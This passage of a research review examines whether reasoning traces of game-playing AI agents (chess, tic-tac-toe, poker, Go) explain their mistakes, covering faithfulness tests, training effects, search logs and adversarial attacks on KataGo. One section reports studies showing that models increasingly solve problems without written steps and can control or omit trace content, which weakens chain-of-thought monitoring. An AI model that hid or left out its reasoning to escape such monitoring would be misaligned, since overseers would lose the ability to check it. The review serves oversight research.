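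A false sentence in the trace could therefore have produced the model's preference for a move only if it came before commitment, although a later one might have kept that preference from changing. An investigator with access to the model can locate commitment by cutting the trace in the same way, but only in hindsight, because a strong preference can still change. When gpt-oss-20b gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, its preference changed at some later point in 8.9% of cases.

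### Reasoning taken from another decision

The model can commit to an action early and still be influenced by its written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues took 396 pairs of decisions in which the agent had chosen different actions, and placed the start of the trace from one decision after the prompt for the other. The model gave the action from the transplanted trace an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they had cut the trace. The action it had originally chosen for the grid in the prompt got only 0.13 to 0.17.

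The smallest cut was about a tenth of the trace. At that stage in ordinary runs, the model gave its eventual action a probability of only about 0.35, so the transplanted passages probably favored one action more strongly than usual. Still, the model often followed reasoning about a different situation even with the correct grid in its prompt. A false description in the trace could therefore override the true one in the prompt, which supports blaming a bad move on a misread board.

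In a second test, the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning that began with a remark about double-checking and then declared the model's second-choice action correct. When the model had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the action in the sentence. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

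The second half of a trace can therefore change the move, but it usually contains nothing that does. The added sentence named an action without giving a reason for it. Tracing a move to an error would instead require correcting a false claim about the board and leaving the model to draw its own conclusion. The model also had to choose immediately, with no chance to check whether the added sentence was true.

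### Bad moves without false beliefs

An agent can also make a bad move when it has the facts right. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much of a bad choice comes from poor information and how much from a failure to act on the information available. They used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activations, to estimate the agent's beliefs about its situation. They then inferred how much the agent valued each situation from the actions it chose.

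Let U(s, a) be the inferred value of the situation that action a leads to from state s. The agent may be unsure which state it is in, so E stands for the average over the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it chose action a, its expected regret is

Δ = E[maxₐ′ U(s, a′)] − E[U(s, a)]

This resembles move loss, except that it uses the agent's inferred values instead of a solver's. It splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

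R = maxₐ′ E[U(s, a′)] − E[U(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ U(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[U(s, a′)]

R, the belief-action gap, is the expected value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. I is the further value it would gain from knowing its state exactly. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have been worth 3.95, and choosing after learning the true state would have been worth 5.34. R is therefore 1.48, I is 1.39 and the total regret is 2.87.

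They calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions, once for an action chosen without reasoning and once for the action chosen after reasoning. The last two columns cover 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All, without reasoning | All, after reasoning | New states, without reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
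| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of exact information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning appears to bring the action closer to the agent's beliefs (lower R) while leaving those beliefs less certain (higher I). The evidence for both findings is weak. The researchers fitted the values to the same kind of actions that R is used to evaluate, so a better fit tends to lower R. In new states, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of actions without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. The rise in I may also reflect a failure of the probes, which found the agent's exact location in only 13.1% of cases after reasoning, even though the location is plainly visible in the prompt.

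The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also asked six questions about the grid at many points along the traces. The model's preference changed from an optimal action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers remained correct. In such cases, an auditor may find no false statement about the board because the model has made none. But the questions covered only nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model could still have been wrong about the route.

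In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared probes with models' own statements in games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. For four of five hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best action for the beliefs the probes found would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

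A false statement by a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the correct information. Sobotka and colleagues also added the probes' findings to the prompt. The added text affected the models' actions more than the same information did inside the models, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. So if correcting a sentence changes a move, the investigator should also check that the new move is better.

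### Correct calculations and wrong choices

Sometimes the trace contains the correct answer but the agent does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, call this the knowing-doing gap. They also trained models on tic-tac-toe, but they measured the gap in a simpler game. The agent has 50 turns to press buttons, each of which gives random rewards with its own unknown average. To play well, it has to try enough buttons to find the best one.

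The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out a standard method called UCB, calculate the score of each button and act on the result. After t turns, the score of button a is

UCB(a) = average reward of a + α·√(log t / N(a))

where N(a) is the number of times the agent has pressed the button and α sets how much it should explore. The second term favours buttons with few presses, and a button that the agent has never tried gets an infinite score. The method therefore requires the agent to try every button before it repeats one.

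The model's calculations ranked the right button first in 87% to 90% of turns (the paper's figures differ slightly). In those turns, the model pressed the right button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. Telling it more forcefully to try new buttons made little difference.

When an agent reaches a sound conclusion but doesn't act on it, the trace shows the failure but not the reason. In Gemma2's case, the reason appears to be a preference for familiar rewards, which became visible only across many turns. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and newer models may follow their own calculations more closely.

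The diagnosis depends on where the gap occurs. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two steps in poker play, from reasoning to a stated decision and from that decision to the action. When the models had to put their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

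A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" put the figure at 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of that was noise, because the models discuss several actions before choosing one and the program often picked the wrong one. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also reports mismatches between reasoning and action, including in OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4.1-mini scored the traces for that paper, so some of those mismatches may be scoring errors.

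The step from reasoning to decision failed more often. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to call. It had just written a rule to raise whenever the gap exceeded five percentage points, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules like this accounted for a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, compared with only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of Haiku's errors of this kind, 99.5% were too cautious.

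These cases come closer to a traced error than Gemma2's, because the invalid step is in the text and a program can find it. Wang's rule simplifies good poker, so breaking it doesn't prove the move was bad. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out cautious remarks, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Those remarks, or the tendency behind them, therefore probably caused many of the misapplications. Nearly all the remaining misapplications were still too cautious.

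## What training does to the written reasoning

Training may cause part of the gap between what a model writes and what it plays, because it usually rewards good results whether or not the text before the move is true.

### How a reward for the move affects the text

GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a variant of it in their chess experiments, with eight attempts per position. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the advantage of that attempt is

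Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8

Training makes every token in an attempt's trace and move more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model trains on the tic-tac-toe position in which O has to block at square 7. It gets a reward of 1 for blocking and 0 for any other move. Five of its eight attempts block, so the average reward is 0.625.

| What the model wrote | Move | Attempts | Advantage of each |
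|---|---|---|---|
| "X threatens square 7." | 7 | 3 | +0.375 |
| "X has no threat." | 7 | 2 | +0.375 |
| "X threatens square 7." | 6 | 1 | −0.625 |
| "X has no threat." | 6 | 2 | −0.625 |

Training equally reinforces the three attempts that identified the threat and blocked it and the two that blocked it without identifying it. The one attempt that identified the threat but played elsewhere makes the true sentence less likely. Overall, though, the true sentence gains 3 × 0.375 − 0.625 = 0.5 and the false one loses 0.5, because the model blocked more often after writing the true one.

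Over many attempts, the average advantage of those that contain a statement S is

P(good move | S) − P(good move)

Training therefore favours true statements when they help the model find good moves. If the model blocks equally often whichever sentence it writes, the difference is zero and training favours neither sentence. Training will even make a false statement such as "Square 7 completes my own line" more common if the model always blocks after writing it.

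By this reasoning, a trace is most likely to lose its connection with the move when the model can already choose good moves without the trace.

### Good moves after unrelated reasoning

Dionisopoulos and colleagues seem to have produced such a model. They started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that played a legal move in only 8% of their test positions, and trained it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning.

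One set of examples, called Best Move, paired each position with an engine's preferred move and no other text. Another, Best Line, gave the next four to six plies of best play, followed by the expected change in the engine's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. Each of the two main training runs relied on one of these sets, with smaller amounts of other material, including reasoning written by other models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers on four tasks, such as playing a good move or picking the best of five, but did not reward accurate or relevant reasoning.

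| Measure | Best Move, before RL | Best Move, after RL | Best Line, before RL | Best Line, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves played | 55% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves (0 worst, 1 best) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Best of five moves found | 29% | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Moves mentioned in the trace that were legal | 48% | 83% | 48% | 88% |
| Judged quality of reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

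Both models became strong for their size. For comparison, the much larger gpt-oss-120b had an average rank of 0.66 and found the best of five moves 57% of the time. But the Best Move model's reasoning got much worse. One of its traces mentions moving the king to f2 and possibly activating the rooks, then ends with b2 to b3, a move that appears nowhere earlier in the trace.

The quality scores came from gpt-oss-120b, which read 400 traces from each model and rated how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well the final answer matched it. The researchers call the last rating faithfulness. The table averages the three ratings, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone. But no rating can be below 1, so the Best Move model, with an average of 2.2, had an average faithfulness rating of at most 4.6.

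The judge is only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers graded samples of 96 and 73 traces without knowing which model wrote them, and their faithfulness ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43. The judge also had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The original Qwen model scored 6.3 for quality, higher than any of the trained models, although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

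Like success in Parfenova's guessing test, a high faithfulness rating means the text fits the move, not that it led to it. A low rating is more useful to an investigator, because text that doesn't fit the move can't explain it.

Training reduced the share of illegal moves mentioned in the traces from 52% to 17% for the Best Move model and to 12% for the Best Line model. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, listed every move mentioned, and a chess program checked whether each was legal. The Best Move model's traces thus became more accurate in this respect, but less relevant. Even after training, that model mentioned illegal moves far more often than it played them, so its choice of move seems to draw on better knowledge of the board than its text does. The check may have wrongly rejected some moves that would have been legal later in the game, though the researchers found such cases to be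 rare.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict whole lines of play learns how the board changes and what the resulting positions are worth, and can then use this knowledge in its written reasoning. Training on single moves may instead make a model good at picking moves but poor at reasoning about them in words. Such a model might just be rationalising a move it has "already decided". This explanation fits the calculation above, but the researchers didn't test it by deleting or altering parts of the traces.

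The benefit of Best Line is also less certain than the two main runs suggest. In nine smaller experiments, the judged quality of the reasoning fell every time during reinforcement learning. It fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 with Best Line and other material. Accurate examples did not prevent the decline, since one of the nine models had trained partly on program-generated descriptions of a search through moves and replies, which contained no false statements, and its score still fell from 4.4 to 2.3.

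Still, a model can play well without producing disconnected text. The strongest model came from a third large run, which trained on Best Move data and then on Best Line data. Its moves had an average rank of 0.83, and its reasoning score barely changed, from 5.1 to 4.8. However, it played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3, possibly because its training had emphasised later stages of the game over openings.

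These results are most relevant to anyone training a language model to specialize in chess, and they all come from one 7-billion-parameter model. A general-purpose model that learns to reason mainly from mathematics and code may never get such intensive training on single moves, so its chess traces could deteriorate less, or in other ways.

### Winning moves beside false statements

A trace can also discuss the right move but give a false reason for it. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, using GRPO with equal rewards for a legal move, a correct move and the required format. The best model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose an optimal move in 8% of positions before training and about 76% after. In complete games against other models, 77% of its moves were optimal.

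Here are two of the positions for which they describe the model's reasoning, with X to move on the left and O to move on the right:

```
. O X      O . .
X . X      X X O
O . O      . X .
```

On the left, the model played the centre, square 4, which completes the middle row and wins. But it wrote that the winning line was the diagonal from square 0 to square 8, which O already blocks at square 8. Correcting this error in the reasoning would not change the move, since the centre wins anyway.

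On the right, X threatens to complete the middle column at square 1. The model wrote that "the board is currently full", although four squares are empty, and played square 6, which lets X win at square 1. Blocking square 1 would have led to a draw, so the move loss is 1.

An auditor who saw only the second trace would probably blame the defeat on the misread board. That may be correct, but the model also misdescribed boards before good moves. In another position, with two X's and one O, it wrote that there were two O's and only one empty square. Nagar and Tan count its move as optimal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four of the six legal moves there lead to a draw, so a random choice would be optimal two times in three. In another of their examples, O has only two legal moves, and both lose. The model claimed that one of them forced a win, and that move counts as optimal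 only because the other also loses.

A false description of the board can accompany a bad move without causing it. The model might misdescribe boards often, whatever it plays, or a hard position might cause both errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 moves, 230 of them bad, and half of its traces misdescribe the board regardless of how good the move is. About 115 of the bad moves will come with a false description that did not cause them, but that would look like an explanation to someone who read only the traces of bad moves.

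A comparison with the traces of good moves would expose this mistake. If false descriptions are equally common in the traces of good and bad moves, they are no evidence about what went wrong. If they accompany 80% of bad moves and 40% of good ones, they are worth testing with reruns. A program could count false descriptions by comparing each described piece with the stored board. Nagar and Tan give individual examples but no such count.

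They also tested whether the model treats equivalent positions alike. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the game, so the best move should rotate or reflect with it. In pairs of equivalent boards with only one optimal move each, the model's two choices corresponded only about 60% of the time. The same test is an easy way to check any principle that an agent states in its trace. If the agent writes that it always blocks an open line but stops blocking when someone rotates the board, the principle doesn't describe its play.

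### What training changed inside the network

To find out what the model had learned, Nagar and Tan trained probes on its internal activations before and after reinforcement learning. They scored each probe by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Information | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
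| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The model's play improved greatly, but the probes detected the strategic situation no better than before. Near the middle of the network, information about the stage of the game became much more prominent and information about whose turn it was became less so. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make more use of facts already explicit in the prompt, instead of developing new strategic concepts.

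In a second experiment, the researchers looked for where the network chooses its move. They took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. As the model was about to answer for one board, they replaced the activations in a late layer, the 25th of 28, with those from the other. The model then played the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. With activations from an unrelated board, it played that board's move in 12 cases. The same replacement in three earlier layers had no effect. The move therefore depends on information about the board in the late layers, and that information could be correct even when the written description is wrong.

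From this evidence, Nagar and Tan argue that measurements inside the network, rather than the trace, settle whether the model reasons. This conclusion is too strong because their probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. While writing its trace, a model could work out that it has to block, and these probes would miss it.

Larger models describe boards more accurately than these small ones, so the small models' rate of false descriptions probably doesn't apply to the leading game agents. Researchers studying those agents still need to compare bad moves with good ones, because the logic of the comparison doesn't depend on model size.

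### Measuring readability in the leading models

Most of the evidence on the strongest models comes from tests of monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. This definition covers mistakes as well as unauthorised behaviour, so a blunder in a game would count.

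*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warned that the monitorability of written reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Later work measured this risk.

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a set of tests in which one model reads another's reasoning and tries to detect a particular property of its behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the result as

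score = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

Suppose the monitor has to detect whether a chess model overlooked a threat. If it flags 90% of the moves where that happened and correctly clears 80% of the others, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every move scores 0 because it clears none, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

On these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning worked better than watching only their actions. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that traces omitting a hint were longer than those admitting it doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it comes from comparing a model's answers to different questions, not from giving the model more room to reason. A hard question might lead to both a longer trace and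 a less complete one.

This suggests that a game agent allowed to think at length leaves a more useful record, at least if another model reads it. But none of these tests required the monitor to find the exact sentence that caused a bad move.

### Solving more without writing

The outlook had worsened a year later, when OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). The paper studied two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

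The first ability increases as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, before it learns to reason at length. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity on the text is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that lower perplexity improved reasoning without a written trace, as did some changes to the network's architecture. draganover (2026) collects further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and describes the link between lower perplexity and this kind of reasoning as strong and consistent. Developers lower perplexity to make models better in general, so they can't easily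 avoid this side effect.

AISI measured the same ability in December 2026, using mathematics problems. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model tested earlier had reached about six minutes. The increase is almost sevenfold, though these times are estimates of difficulty. Draganover cites a press report that Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs a token through the same layers more than once. If that is true, it might explain part of the increase.

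This finding plausibly carries over to games. Even gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much older model, played respectable chess by naming its moves directly. METR's reassuring result applied to problems that a model could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and fewer chess positions will meet that condition as models learn to solve more without writing. Their traces could then resemble the Best Move model's, in which good moves followed reasoning that played little part in choosing them.

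It is unknown how far this has already happened, because results on mathematics problems don't show how well Astra would play chess without a trace. Its play in Game Arena may still depend on some of what it writes. A match between Astra with written reasoning and Astra without it would give a first estimate of how much.

### Control over what the trace contains

The second measure is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the content of its reasoning. A researcher might tell it to solve a problem without mentioning a certain fact. A model that can do this could give the same answer for the same reason and leave that reason out of the trace.

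In March 2026 OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and welcomed the result. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning. Less encouragingly, the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Since the two results differ, whether later training increases or reduces control probably depends on the kind of training and not just the amount.

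AISI's December tests also suggest that models are gaining control over what they write in their traces. When explicitly told to leave out specified content, recent models did so better than earlier ones, but they still struggled in traces tens of thousands of words long, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

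It is less clear that this matters for game agents. Chess harnesses don't normally include instructions to hide anything, and an agent playing an ordinary game has no obvious reason to leave out why it made a move. But some harnesses specify what an explanation should contain. Game Arena's poker prompt calls for concepts such as pot odds, and a model with more control over its text may be better able to supply them whether or not they affected its decision. The controllability tests didn't cover this possibility.

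### Rewarding informative traces

Training can also improve the connection between the trace and the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that rewarding checkable answers is sometimes enough to do this. In the chess experiments, illegal moves similarly fell as a side effect of training, although the text also became less relevant.

A more deliberate method rewards the model for writing traces that are informative about its own answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, base the reward on mutual information. If X is the position, T the trace and Y the move, the standard definition is

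I(T; Y | X) = E[log₂ p(Y | X, T) − log₂ p(Y | X)]

where E is the average over traces and moves. Suppose a model plays square 7 in half of its attempts and square 6 in the other half. If it plays square 7 with a probability of 0.95 after a particular trace, that trace and move contribute log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits. If the probability is 0.5 whatever the model writes, the trace is worth nothing.

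The method needs neither labelled examples nor a second model to judge the traces. This avoids the known danger that a model trained to pass a monitor's checks may learn to write whatever passes them.

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative after training to shorten them, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Training therefore does not have to leave traces less readable, though developers would have to choose to add this stage.

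An important limitation of mutual information for diagnosing a lost game is that it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true. "Square 7 already holds a piece, so I'll play square 6" is highly informative about the move even if square 7 is empty. So is "I'll play square 6" alone, which would be useless to an investigator because it gives no reason for the move.

A reward for good moves might supply part of the missing incentive to write true statements. In the earlier calculation, that reward stopped favouring true statements when the model's move no longer depended on what it wrote. If a reward for informative traces restored the dependence, false statements about the board would lead to bad moves more often, so the reward for good moves would discourage such statements. Bakker and Anwar's results do not test this argument, because they concern matters such as unsafe responses and not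 the choice of a move.

Chess would be a good place to test the method. Dionisopoulos and colleagues have released their trained models, so researchers could apply the method to the Best Move model and check whether the model's reasoning again leads to its moves, whether more of its statements about the board are true, and how much playing strength it loses.

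## In what sense a policy trained for win rate is opaque

A learned policy has no written reasoning that could mislead an investigator, but people usually complain that it is opaque. That word covers three separate properties. The agent may state no reasons for its moves. Its internals may be unreadable, so that even someone who inspects every number in the program can't follow how it gets from a position to a move. Or its objective may specify only the result, not how to win.

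### Agents that are opaque in different ways

| Agent | States reasons | Readable internals | Objective includes how to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table filled in by a solver | No | Yes | No |
| Chess engine with a hand-written evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | No | Rarely |

Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a solver can store a best move for each. The table contains no reasons, and its moves are chosen only by the final result. But if a wrong entry makes O lose by playing square 6 instead of blocking at square 7, anyone can look up the position and change the 6 to a 7. This fixes the fault completely, and nobody needs to know why the entry was wrong.

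In a traditional chess engine, programmers write the evaluation themselves. A very simple one might be

score = material + 0.1 × (extra legal moves) − 0.5 × (pawns missing in front of the king)

Suppose a capture wins a pawn, which adds 1 to the engine's score, but draws one of its own pawns away from its king, which subtracts 0.5. The score rises by 0.5, so the engine captures and then loses to an attack on its king. The engine outputs no explanation for the capture, but an investigator can work out the reason from the formula and try a larger weight for the king's shelter. With a weight of 1.5, the capture would lower the score by 0.5. A real engine repeats this arithmetic over millions of positions, which makes it laborious to follow, but every quantity in it has a name.

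AlphaZero is opaque in all three senses. Its parameters have no names, and even specialists struggle to explain what the network does with them. In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robotics, called it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network can stand in for such a deep search. A language-model agent's internals are equally hard to read, so its trace gives stated reasons but doesn't remove the other two kinds of opacity.

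### What the win rate leaves out

AlphaZero learns to maximise the expected result. Ignoring draws, a position it wins 99% of the time is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, regardless of how it wins.

Suppose a chess program is a rook and a knight ahead, a lead of about eight pawns. Move A keeps all the material and wins 99.0% of the time. Move B gives up the knight to force an exchange of queens, which leaves a lead of five pawns but a much simpler position, and wins 98.9% of the time. The expected result falls from 0.980 to 0.978, and errors in the win estimates could easily be larger than that difference. If B won 99.1% of the time, it would be the better move.

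A human reviewer may well record B as a serious error. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) calculates move loss from an engine's score, usually in hundredths of a pawn, as earlier researchers had done for the games of world champions. On that scale B loses 300, as much as losing a knight for nothing in a level position. With an exact solver, B's loss would be zero as long as the position was still won.

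The exchange of queens makes B unusually cheap, but losing a knight generally matters less to a player who is far ahead. A rough rule of thumb converts a lead of e pawns into a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−e/4)):

| Lead before | Lead after losing a knight | Winning probability | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 50.0% → 15.1% | 34.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 99.0% → 94.7% | 4.3 |
| 12 | 9 | 99.9% → 99.4% | 0.5 |

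The reviewer should therefore compare winning probabilities before calling a move a blunder.

In Go, the player with more points wins, and the margin doesn't matter. A program that leads by 20 points can give away five to remove the last danger on the board. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, was known for such slack moves when it was far ahead by its own estimate. According to an interview that Lantz published in *Go Lives*, early Go programs gave no estimate of the score in points, and KataGo, a later open-source program, became more useful to students because it did. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether a program gave up points for safety or by mistake.

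Slack moves are harmless only if the program really is winning. If its win estimate is wrong, the same moves can lose the game.

### What a search log contains

A search log can contain the network's probability P, the visit count n and the average win estimate Q for each available move, and the same numbers for every later position the program examined. The program normally plays the move with the most visits.

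AlphaZero-style programs send each new simulation through the move with the highest value of roughly

Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

where N is the total number of simulations so far and c is a constant. Suppose a program has lost after playing A, when B, a sacrifice, would have won. With c equal to 1, its log after 800 simulations looks like this:

| Move | P | n | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 780 | 0.60 |
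| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.28 | 19 | Lower than A |

The formula gives A a value of 0.60 + 0.70 × 28.3/781, or about 0.63, and B a value of 0.10 + 0.02 × 28.3/2, or about 0.38. The program therefore keeps examining A. It examined B once, evaluated a position with less material and never reached the winning continuation.

An investigator can test this explanation by raising B's probability to 0.20 and running the search again. B would then get about ten simulations even if its average stayed at 0.10, which might be enough to find the continuation. If the program then plays B, the low probability caused the blunder. If the log had instead shown 300 simulations for B and still a low average, the likely fault would be bad win estimates further down the tree.

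The network's move choice and its win estimate can also contradict each other. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined chess puzzles in which Leela's network, without search, chose a wrong move although its intermediate layers had favoured the right one. In 97.0% of these cases, the network's win estimate was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. A program could flag such contradictions without access to the intermediate layers.

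### Whether the log is better than prose

The main argument for the search log is that it doesn't have the faithfulness problem. The visit counts determine the move, so the log can't leave out the real cause. It contains the exact numbers the program used, and an investigator can change any of them and repeat the calculation. Language models' reasoning traces, by contrast, often omit hints that changed the answer and can include a long line of play that has no effect on the move.

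However, the log contains no reasons for its estimates. The win estimate of 0.10 after B is wrong, and correcting it would change the move, so it plays much the same role as a false statement that leads to an error in a reasoning trace. But the correction applies to only one position. If a trace contained a general mistake such as "A sacrifice is never worth a knight", a reader would know which other positions to test. A reader with only the log has to collect many wrong estimates and guess what they have in common.

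The log's size is a smaller problem, because a program can search it for moves with high probabilities and few visits, or for estimates that changed suddenly. The log is better evidence than prose of what produced the move, although a reader can get more ideas from prose about what kind of mistake it was. A policy that plays without search leaves much less of a record.

### A simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

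The best-documented investigation of an error by a policy that produces no reasoning trace concerns Go. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe.

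Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could not see the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could query the network about any position and did so during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

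The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The second adversary found a way to capture a large ring of stones. These are its results against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
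| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary loses to human amateurs.

People can use the strategy too, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how. The attacker builds a small living group inside the program's territory and lets the program surround it. The attacker then loosely encircles the program's surrounding stones and starts filling their liberties. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending, making slack moves like those AlphaGo made when it was far ahead. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned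 the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Finding the cause without a trace

In a typical defeat, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. The mistakes came earlier, when KataGo played elsewhere instead of defending, and its log shows nothing alarming at those moves.

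A stronger engine would normally find a policy's mistakes, but KataGo was the strongest engine available. David Wu, its creator, reported in the LessWrong discussion that three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, misjudged circular groups just as badly. Measuring move loss with any of these engines could have made the fatal moves look harmless. The reliable evidence of a mistake was the capture of the group, which depends only on the rules.

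Progress came from editing positions. Wu compared rings that closed on themselves with similar shapes that had a gap, keeping the inner group surrounded. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly on the outside or were shared with the inner group. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by a single stone, and found that a few signals in the network's 26th layer changed sharply when the ring was broken.

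Wu then proposed a mechanism based on KataGo's convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. A ring with 8 liberties might be counted as having 16 after two laps, so the program would evaluate it as safe from an inner group with 10, even though the ring would lose the race.

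Wu estimated that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training does little to teach the network a better method. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. The LessWrong post's author doubted that it was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the explanation, because they contain no large ring.

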